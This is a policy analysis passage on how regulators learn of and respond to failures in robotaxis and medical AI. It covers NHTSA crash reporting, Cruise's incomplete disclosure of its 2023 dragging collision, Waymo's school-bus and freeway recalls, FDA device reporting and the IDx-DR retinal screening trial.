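Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often began several days later. Most companies also contact NHTSA directly after a notable crash, as Waymo says it did on the day its car hit the girl in Santa Monica. The longer deadline therefore does little harm when a company is forthcoming, but when a company isn't, a fleet the size of Waymo's can drive another two million miles in the four extra days.

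The amendment also introduced a $1,000 damage threshold for reporting minor ADS crashes, except when the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Companies no longer have to file duplicate reports of one crash or confirm each month that they have nothing to report. NHTSA expects these and other changes to cut annual paperwork from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

For Level 2 systems, NHTSA no longer requires a crash report solely because a vehicle had to be towed. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticises the change and argues that the department should have strengthened the programme instead. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a Reuters report that Donald Trump's transition team had recommended repealing the reporting requirement altogether.

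In May 2026, after reviewing fourteen comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains the decision and announces a plan to write the order into permanent regulation. The order's current three-year term ends in April 2028. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a 19 November round-up of the agency's actions, mentions no further change to the order.

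### Dangerous driving without a crash

If a car passes a stopped school bus, blocks an ambulance or drives through a construction zone at speed but doesn't crash, the order doesn't require a report. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo's cars have driven through construction zones at speed.

People outside the companies revealed many such events. Austin's school district found Waymo's violations with cameras on its buses. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation after a media report of a Waymo passing a bus in Atlanta. In San Bruno, California, police officers saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn. Rachael Knudsen, a journalist, reported on her own ride through the Atlanta floods. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) describes a letter of 8 July in which NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering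 with police and other first responders.

A school district without cameras on its buses may never learn that self-driving cars are passing them. The cars' operator logs every trip, but if the software didn't recognise a bus, it may not have flagged the encounter for review. Regulators therefore need both company data and outside reports.

NHTSA declined to add near misses to the order because reporting them would increase the burden on companies. It already uses complaints, police reports and news coverage to decide what to investigate, and wants to keep the order focused on the kinds of report that have helped most in past investigations. A general duty to report near misses would also be hard to apply, because one company might log every hard brake and another only the most frightening ones, which would make the more careful company look worse.

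The objection is much weaker for a short list of specific events that are fairly easy to define, such as passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane or obstructing an emergency vehicle. NHTSA estimates that each crash report takes two hours, so 500 extra reports a year would add 1,000 hours, about 5% of the current total.

Some rules elsewhere already cover more than crashes. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Officers like those in San Bruno now have a formal response, but only to violations they see. The European Union's 2022 type-approval rules require manufacturers to report certain events even if nobody is hurt, including when a vehicle operates outside its domain or fails to reach a minimal risk condition.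 The UN rules adopted in June 2026 also rely on monitoring vehicles in service.

Federal officials want to replace what NHTSA calls an "onerous patchwork" of state laws. In July 2026 the transportation secretary asked Congress for national data-sharing and a pilot programme that would override state rules. If Congress overrode California's notices without creating a federal equivalent, regulators would lose one of their few formal sources of information on failures that don't involve a crash.

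### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to General Motors' Cruise. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car began pulling over out of traffic. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

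Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that staff played or tried to play the full video in these meetings. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise described it to them. Journalists saw a video that ended before the dragging began. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

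California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video from Cruise on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned.

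The penalties came the following year:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information about the crash |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports under the order |
| US Department of Justice | $500,000 | A false report meant to influence a federal investigation |

Cruise admitted to the false report in an agreement that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. Quinn Emanuel had earlier concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report its mileage and its cars' traffic violations, which the general order does not require.

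General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi service in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. The collision was therefore not the only cause, but the service never recovered from losing its permits. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum beside the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on Cruise, so losing permission to operate was a far greater punishment.

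Without the dragging, the collision looked like one that a human driver had started and the robotaxi had tried to avoid. The dragging revealed a different failure, in which a manoeuvre meant to make the car safe could seriously injure someone trapped beneath it. Any Cruise car with the same software might have done the same. Cruise kept carrying passengers for more than three weeks after the collision, and for much of that time at least one regulator with the power to stop it did not know about the failure.

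The argument for deploying a system that still fails depends on somebody being able to intervene. A company that monitors its own failures closely can still keep regulators from intervening by hiding those failures. Hiding one serious failure also casts doubt on the rest of the company's safety case, since outsiders have to trust the company about simulations and near misses they cannot see.

NHTSA has rejected proposals for independent verification of every crash report, because checking would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. A compromise would be to require the full video and vehicle log soon after any crash that seriously injures someone. Britain has instead strengthened the penalty through its Automated Vehicles Act, which makes it a crime for companies responsible for self-driving vehicles to withhold safety information or give false information. The offence is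 more serious if somebody dies or is badly injured as a result.

### Medical devices and the MAUDE database

Manufacturers of medical devices in the US must tell the FDA when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The normal deadline is 30 days, or five working days if protecting public health requires urgent action. Importers, hospitals and some other facilities also have reporting duties, but hospitals need not report malfunctions, and doctors' offices are exempt. Many primary care practices that might use IDx-DR therefore have no legal duty to report its mistakes.

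The reports go into a public database, the Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE). In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested how well the database works for AI by linking 823 FDA-cleared AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

Two products accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One identifies microbes from laboratory samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are unusually bad, since their makers may report problems more diligently. Nobody can use the database to compare failure rates, because it doesn't record how often people use each device.

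| Type of report | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | 857 | 90.9% |
| Injury | 84 | 8.9% |
| Death | 2 | 0.2% |

The categories of death, injury and malfunction are unreliable. The narratives of both death reports indicated no link to the device. One injury report concerned a heart patient who received a false negative result, which the manufacturer traced to an analyst's mistake rather than the software. But two reports about a remote monitoring system described emergency alerts that never reached the right staff. These were classed only as malfunctions, although a repeat could kill someone.

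The reports also lacked context. None gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30%, compared with 13%. These details matter because an AI device can work well in one clinic and badly in another with different patients or staff.

Few AI devices appear in the database. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported adverse events for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Both rates are lower than those for other devices cleared by the same route. AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice and report their failures.

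### When a wrong result isn't a malfunction

Babic and colleagues note that if a device estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and the patient is healthy, that result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients that estimate and only 30 have the disease, it is badly calibrated. This problem is visible only across a group of patients, and the reporting system collects individual cases.

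IDx-DR returns a plain result instead of a probability, but its mistakes are just as hard to report. In its trial, it missed 25 of 198 patients with disease, so a similar miss rate in use is expected. If a new camera or a different group of patients raised the number to 45 out of 198, each missed patient would look the same as the earlier ones. A doctor who found the disease a year later might also assume it had developed since the test.

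Staff may also work around a poor tool without telling anyone. Babic and colleagues imagine doctors in an emergency department who find a triage system unhelpful and start to ignore it. Nobody suffers a reportable injury, and the manufacturer may never hear of the problem. In other cases, people misread a correct output, and the database may record their mistake as a device malfunction or not record it at all.

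Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on performance and on substantial changes in training data and conditions of use. These updates could reveal a decline in performance that no single case would show. They would still depend on clinics confirming the correct diagnosis for enough patients, which takes time and money.

### Comparing the two systems

| | NHTSA's order, for an ADS | FDA's device reports |
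|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A physical impact, whoever was at fault | Death or serious injury linked to the device, or a malfunction that could cause either |
| Usual deadline | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | 30 days |
| Near misses | Not included | Included if someone recognises a dangerous malfunction |
| Denominator | No mileage | No count of uses |
| Publication | Monthly, with some fields redacted | Public database, with many fields blank |

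Both systems can make a careful company look dangerous because they count reports without measuring how much each product is used. Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes by late 2024, most of them involving driver assistance. According to Engadget, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla had more such cars on the road than its rivals and collected more crash data in real time. A company that collects less data will learn of fewer crashes and report fewer. NHTSA says it designed the order to warn of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can request mileage when it investigates.

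Each regulator could borrow a reporting rule from the other. Under the FDA's test for malfunctions, a company would have to report a robotaxi that drove past a school bus while children were boarding, because a repeat could kill a child. The FDA could require reports of an event that is as easy to recognise as a collision. For retinal screening, that event might be a doctor finding serious disease within six months of a negative result. If manufacturers also reported the number of tests, the FDA could see whether such cases were becoming more common.

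## Recalls and failures that return after a fix

Once NHTSA learns of a dangerous failure, it can open a defect investigation, which may lead to a recall. Waymo recalled its driving software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses, and again in June 2026 because they had entered freeway construction zones. Both kinds of failure happened again after Waymo had reported a completed fix.

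### From a complaint to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation handles these cases, which can have up to six steps:

1. **Preliminary evaluation.** Investigators look into a possible defect after complaints, crash reports or news coverage. Members of the public can also petition for an investigation.
2. **Information request.** NHTSA sends the manufacturer questions, with a deadline and penalties for incomplete answers.
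3. **Engineering analysis.** Investigators study the scope and severity of the problem in more depth.
4. **Recall.** A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect files a report on the defect, the number of vehicles and how it learned of the problem.
5. **Remedy.** The manufacturer corrects the defect. If it has no remedy when it files, it must describe one later in an amended report.
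6. **Recall query.** If failures continue, NHTSA investigates whether the remedy was adequate and whether the recall covered enough vehicles.

A manufacturer can file a recall at any point, so many cases skip a step.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo when a remote worker may let a car pass a stopped school bus. It requested video from 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after, and a list of every related software change since March 2020. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which would let investigators calculate a failure rate.

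How soon an investigation starts depends partly on how NHTSA learns of the problem. A mandatory crash report led NHTSA to open *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) five days after the Santa Monica collision. The school-bus investigation, prompted by a news story, opened 25 days after the event.

### Recalling software that is already installed

Waymo calls its recalls voluntary, but federal law requires manufacturers to notify NHTSA once they decide in good faith that a defect affects safety (quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*). This duty applies even if the company has already repaired every vehicle.

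In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars. Between 2022 and 2024, its cars had hit gates, chains and similar barriers in at least seven low-speed crashes. Waymo had finished updating the affected cars in late December 2024, more than four months before the recall.

Waymo has described its software recalls as notices that it intends to fix a problem and said they do not take vehicles out of service, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. The company owns the cars, so it has no buyers to notify and no dealers to supply with parts.

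The recall is valuable because it creates a public record. The company has to state what went wrong, which software releases had the defect and when it finished the fix. Outsiders can then compare that date with the dates of later failures, as NHTSA eventually did with the school buses.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Waymo designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change could cause a car that had stopped for a school bus to calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

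Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. On 22 September one of its cars in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its far side, close to children who were getting off. The local station WXIA-TV broadcast video of the car, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

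NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation on 17 October. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

Waymo's account of the defect also starts on 22 September, when the company identified a car through field monitoring that had slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo did not name the city, so it is unclear whether this was the Atlanta incident. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal update schedule, and all affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

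Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet, since it took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. In one incident the district reported, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", according to Government Technology.

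The district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pickup and drop-off times until it could ensure the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, it believed its cars now behaved better than human drivers in this situation.

On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall report, filed eight days later, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

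The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a car in Austin passed a bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. The NTSB reports that Austin's school district recorded another incident two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. The district has documented at least 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools have documented six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

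On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents investigators had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the remedy. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

### Freeway construction zones

One Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo's safety committee began reviewing these events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operation tracked and responded to closures.

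On 18 May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Elliot Slade, who was riding in a Waymo through a construction zone that month, said it sped up despite the signs and lights. Police followed it until it left the freeway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

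Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the issue on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 driving systems. Waymo filed its first report with NHTSA on 17 June and promised an update once it had deployed a remedy.

NHTSA's amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 2 July, describes that remedy. New software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slows the car if it may be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one. It installed the software between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

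Waymo extended freeway service to Austin in September. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents in the company's next recall, from 1 October up to 6 November.

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. Video of the attempt spread widely on social media. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

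California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways on 11 November, for both testing and passenger service. The department called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective action. By 17 November Waymo had also suspended freeway trips in its other markets. The company said it wanted "to evaluate our performance", according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

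Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The closed-lane recall had no permanent remedy. At the end of the month, Waymo was still working on one, and the cars were still off the freeways.

The other recall followed the collision of 8 May and concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. Waymo began installing a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November. According to AutoSpies, the recall came so much later partly because NHTSA and the company had been discussing how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

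### The same behaviour from different causes

The people at risk care whether a dangerous behaviour stops, and a software fix that removes one cause may not stop it. If a car can pass a stopped bus for three different reasons, fixing one completely still leaves the other two.

| Events | What the cars did | Known cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Slowed or stopped, then drove on | Software calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle | Update completed 17 November |
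| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Stopped, then drove on | Wrong answer from a remote worker; NTSB still investigating | No specific fix announced |
| Phoenix freeways, April 2026 | Passed ramp closure signs | Failure to recognise the signs | Better tracking of planned closures |
| Bay Area freeways, 18 May 2026 | Drove between cones into closed lanes | Too much weight on other hazards, failure to recognise the zone, or both | Software update in June |
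| Freeways, October and November 2026 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving | Not yet explained | No freeway trips |

The remote worker's mistake was unrelated to the prediction change that Waymo repaired in November, so the update could have worked as intended and still not prevented that violation. But the car's behaviour fits Waymo's description of the recalled defect, in which a car stops for a bus and then proceeds too early. NHTSA's query is meant to establish what caused the other violations after the fix. If most of them had new causes, Waymo mistook one cause for the whole problem, but if the old cause was still active, the repair itself failed.

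On the freeways, the April measures relied heavily on knowing in advance where closures would be. They could not help a car that misread the cones in front of it, as happened in May. The June remedy addressed both weaknesses, so the autumn incidents are harder to attribute to a gap in what it covered. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances", according to The Straits Times, but has not yet said whether they share a cause with the May incidents. The attempt to pass the highway patrol may be a separate problem, since a rolling roadblock has no cones or signs.

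The August 2025 release also shows how an update can create a failure without adding a faulty feature. The software already had a feature that kept cars out of the way of priority vehicles, and it became dangerous only when engineers changed the predictions it relied on. Testing each part separately could easily miss this, so the developer has to retest whole behaviours, such as staying stopped for a bus, with every release.

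A staged rollout would probably not have caught the problem either. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, while its fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. If 5% of the fleet had used the new software for three weeks, those vehicles would have driven about 300,000 miles and, at the same citation rate, received only about a quarter of a citation on average.

### Showing that a fix worked

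Waymo wrote that it deployed the school-bus update after "successful validation", without describing the tests. Its amended freeway report doesn't describe any validation.

Engineers can first replay the recorded failures in simulation with the new software. If the car now stays behind the bus, they have probably removed the cause they identified. They also need new encounters to find out whether the behaviour has become rarer on the road. If the cars used to pass one stopped bus in 500 and the update did nothing, they would still have about a one in seven chance of getting through the next 1,000 encounters without a violation.

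By the rule of three, about 1,500 encounters without a violation would rule out the old failure rate with 95% confidence. That would show only that the cars have improved. Showing that they meet a stricter target, such as one violation in 10,000 encounters, would take about 30,000.

Freeway closures are harder to test because the failures come in clusters. Five cars failed in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. If a confusing layout misleads every car that reaches it, 100 successful trips past one clearly marked closure provide little more evidence than a single trip. Waymo needs to count how many different closures its cars have passed, including badly marked ones. The June remedy may have looked successful for three months because the cars met few layouts that could make it fail.

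Waymo's statement that it had gone seven months without a school-bus citation has a similar problem. The record is encouraging, but schools were on holiday for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation. The first event that Waymo linked to the defect led to no citation. If one violation in five results in a citation, 10,000 encounters without a citation would still be compatible with a violation rate of about one in 670. The statement did not include the number of encounters or the violations that Waymo's own monitoring had found.

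NHTSA's finding also needs careful reading, because the update may have helped a good deal without being an adequate remedy. Most of the known incidents came after the fix, but that period was much longer and the fleet was driving more. Suppose there were 20 violations in the eight weeks before the fix, when the fleet drove two million miles a week, and 30 in the 17 school weeks from then to the end of March, when it drove 3.8 million a week. The rate would have fallen by more than 60%, from 1.25 to 0.46 per million miles.

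### What the crash rate could not show

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus defect or the autumn freeway incidents, so neither added to its crash count. A dangerous behaviour can go unnoticed in that count for a long time. If passing a loading school bus had a 1 in 500 chance of injuring a child, the 25 violations documented in Austin and Atlanta would cause 0.05 injuries on average. Human drivers would have had about 93 crashes that injured pedestrians over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026, so a difference of 0.05 would be too small to notice. The published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways, so it could not reveal a problem there.

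When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the fleet had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better". A good overall record is a reason to keep the taxis running while engineers repair a defect, but it gives much less support for running them in the conditions where the defect appears, if the company can exclude those conditions and keep the rest of the service.

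### Who restricted the cars, and when

| Failure | First known event | Restriction | Imposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None reported | |
| Planned freeway closures | 11 April 2026 | Freeway limits after reviews that began on 20 April | Waymo |
| Officers directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | None reported | |
| Coned-off freeway lanes | 18 May 2026 | Freeway limits on 19 May | Waymo |
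| Closed freeway lanes, after the June remedy | 1 October 2026 or soon after | California freeways on 11 November, other US freeways by 17 November | California DMV, then Waymo |

Waymo also narrowed its operations because of flooding on the same day that a car was swept into a creek. That quick response makes its autumn delay on freeways harder to defend. Waymo may have recognised some of the October incidents only in a later review, but the highway patrol video was public within days, and its driverless cars were still using freeways on 9 November, as the incidents that day show.

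Restricting service for school buses would have been more difficult. Buses stop on ordinary streets throughout the city, so keeping cars away from school buildings would have left many stops uncovered. To avoid the hazard completely, Waymo would have needed to suspend service in Austin whenever buses were running. If that meant four hours every weekday, it would have lost about 12% of the week, including some of the busiest hours. Some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead, and five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo on 12 January.

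Those are good reasons against a permanent restriction. But Waymo's refusal was based on its belief that the November update had solved the problem, and the district was reporting evidence that it had not. A temporary suspension in one city, lasting until the cars had completed enough encounters without an error while a supervising driver was on board, would have been a modest burden, affecting far fewer trips than the nationwide freeway suspension a year later.

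Waymo could have made its cars wait for a remote worker's confirmation after losing sight of an officer directing traffic, but the cars would have stopped for longer and remote staff would have had more work.

### Did the safeguards work?

Waymo can reasonably argue that its monitoring and restrictions worked while the failures were still only violations. By its account, field monitoring found the first school-bus event linked to the defect, and its engineers identified the cause within weeks. In May it took its cars off freeways a day after the Bay Area incidents. Waymo reported no injuries from the school-bus defect or the autumn freeway incidents.

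The lack of injuries is weak evidence for that view. Austin, Atlanta and Waymo's freeway filings together account for 49 known events. If each had a 1% chance of injuring someone, there would still be a 61% chance that none did. Crediting the safeguards requires evidence that they reduced the number or the danger of the events.

Critics can point out that outsiders exposed many of the failures. A television station prompted the federal investigation, a school district with cameras on its buses disputed the fix, and a state regulator ended freeway driving in California before Waymo suspended it elsewhere. Waymo's release review had approved the software that introduced the school-bus defect. After the June remedy, the company returned its cars to freeways and expanded to another city. Closed-lane incidents resumed within weeks of that expansion.

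The evidence supports Waymo on detecting problems and, in the spring, on responding to them, but it supports the critics on how the company decided that a problem was solved. Waymo lifted its freeway restrictions twice before the failure returned, and it kept serving Austin during school hours, relying on a fix that did not end the violations. In each case Waymo judged its own fix, and there was no published test that outsiders could use to check its judgement.

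California now requires Waymo to show the DMV that its corrective action works, including around construction zones and emergency vehicles, before driverless freeway trips can resume. According to CBS News, the DMV's announcement does not specify how many closures the cars must handle correctly. Waymo can keep collecting this evidence with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can intervene if a car drives toward the cones.

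## Medical AI: proving performance within a narrow intended use

Medical AI has operating limits too. The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, meaning the purpose, patients, users and setting for which the manufacturer has shown that it works.

IDx-DR, the retinal screening software now sold as LumineticsCore, has a narrow intended use. The limits below come from the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces.

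| Element | Inside the intended use | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Disease | More than mild diabetic retinopathy, including swelling of the central retina | Glaucoma and all other diseases |
| Patients | Adults with diagnosed diabetes and no visual symptoms | Anyone already diagnosed with retinopathy |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 | Every other model |
| Images | Two sharp colour photographs of each eye | Blurred pictures, scanned prints |
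| User and setting | Trained staff in primary care | Untrained staff |

The software receives only four photographs, which don't show whether a patient has had blurred vision for a month. Clinic staff therefore have to enforce most of the limits on its use.

The camera restriction is still in force, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the company ran at eight clinics when it developed a version for a cheaper handheld camera. The handheld camera takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina, so the original results could not be assumed to apply.

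When software has a narrow purpose, a patient who hears "not detected" may wrongly conclude that her eyes are healthy. In the trial that supported authorisation, the software did not flag six patients who had a possible sign of glaucoma. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. The company must warn users that people with diabetes still need separate glaucoma checks.

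### The pivotal trial

Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults between January and July 2017. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR. A certified photographer then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. Neither the photographers nor the experts knew the software's results.

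IDx paid for the trial but could not influence the results once the trial had started, because an outside firm had locked the software and kept the images and results from IDx until the end.

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the software clears. Abràmoff and colleagues set two thresholds for each measure in advance: a goal and a lower value that the trial had to rule out.

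| Measure | Value to rule out | Goal | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

These results include small statistical adjustments. The raw figures were 87.4% (173 of 198 patients) and 89.5% (556 of 621).

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the software exceeded its goals. Its measured sensitivity was above the 85% goal, but the confidence interval extends below it. The trial therefore shows that the true sensitivity is well above 75%, but doesn't establish that it is above 85%. The evidence on specificity is stronger because the whole interval lies above the goal.

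Forty participants lacked a completed expert grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, and the lower bound of the interval would still have been above 75%. The missing gradings therefore don't undermine the main result.

### Missed cases and false alarms per 1,000 patients

The number of mistakes depends on the prevalence p, the share of patients who have the disease. For N patients who receive a result:

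missed cases = N × p × (1 − sensitivity)

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

About 19% of the trial participants whom clinics recruited in the ordinary way had the disease. The clinics also sought out patients with poorly controlled blood sugar, which raised the overall figure to 24%. The table uses the raw trial rates and two rounder values for prevalence.

| Per 1,000 patients with a result | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 10% |
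|---|---|---|
| Disease detected | 175 | 87 |
| Disease missed | 25 | 13 |
| False alarms | 84 | 94 |
| Correctly cleared | 716 | 806 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 68% | 48% |

A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, a visit that guidelines already recommend every year for people with diabetes. The missed cases are more serious, but the FDA accepted them after weighing benefits against risks.

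Most of the missed disease was at an early stage. The software flagged every patient whose retinopathy was above the lowest grade the trial counted as disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. However, a separate scan of retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight, in 19 patients, and the software missed three of them.

The FDA also counted on repeat screening to catch missed cases, but the software would probably miss the same patient again if the test were repeated the next day. In a side study described in the FDA's summary, staff tested 24 patients ten times each, and 23 got the same result every time. Screening a year later helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see, and only if the patient comes back.

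The strongest argument for the software is that it can reach people who would otherwise go without an examination. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease and only half of all patients would see an eye doctor. Even if the doctors made no mistakes, 100 cases would go undetected, four times as many as the software misses. Doctors also miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a similar standard.

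Detection helps only if patients then get treatment. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes an American programme that combined IDx-DR with human graders. Within three months, 35.5% of its patients attended a follow-up appointment, compared with 12% of patients screened without the software. The programme didn't assign patients at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap. At a 35.5% attendance rate, 113 of the 175 patients whose disease the software detected would not have seen a specialist after three months, far more than the 25 whose disease it missed.

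### Refusing to give a result

Before IDx-DR looks for disease, a separate algorithm checks the focus, exposure, colour and field of view of the photographs. If the photographs are inadequate, the software gives no diagnosis. In the trial, staff could make three attempts, widen the patient's pupils with eye drops, and then make three more. A patient who still has no result should see an eye doctor. Like a self-driving car that makes a safe stop, software that withholds a diagnosis depends on a person to take over.

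Of the 852 trial participants with a completed expert grading, 33 (3.9%) never got a result from the software. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that treated a missing result as negative would have missed those ten cases in addition to the 25.

A German hospital had a much higher refusal rate. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 inpatients with diabetes. They used no eye drops and allowed no second attempt after a refusal, to imitate a busy clinic without an eye doctor. Staff could not photograph 10.5% of the patients, and the software refused the images of another 26.1%.

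The missing retries and eye drops could explain most of the difference from the American trial, where the first attempt also produced no usable images for 35% of patients. But there were other differences. Some patients were children, some had already been treated for retinopathy, and staff used a second camera model for some patients. The US intended use excludes all three.

Refusals were more common among some patients than others. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm received a diagnosis. Patients who received one were 46 years old on average, while those whom staff couldn't photograph were 64. A clinic that failed to follow up refusals would therefore neglect its older patients most. Image quality also depended on practice. A medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months.

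When the software did grade a patient, it matched the eye doctor's examination in 54% of cases, gave a more severe grade in 41% and a milder one in 5%. Hunfeld and colleagues regard grading too severely as the safer kind of error, though it sends more people to specialists unnecessarily. Some of the disagreements may be due to the doctors' mistakes, but when ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, the software's grade was still more severe in 44% of cases.

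Better equipment may reduce how often a system rejects images taken without eye drops. AEYE Health's *New Real-World Data Shows AEYE-DS Autonomous AI Achieving a 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that a rival system produced results for 245 of 256 patients at an Israeli clinic. The operator was a novice who had one hour's training and used a newer Topcon camera. This is a company press release about one operator at one clinic, and a high success rate is an improvement only if the system still rejects images it can't read.

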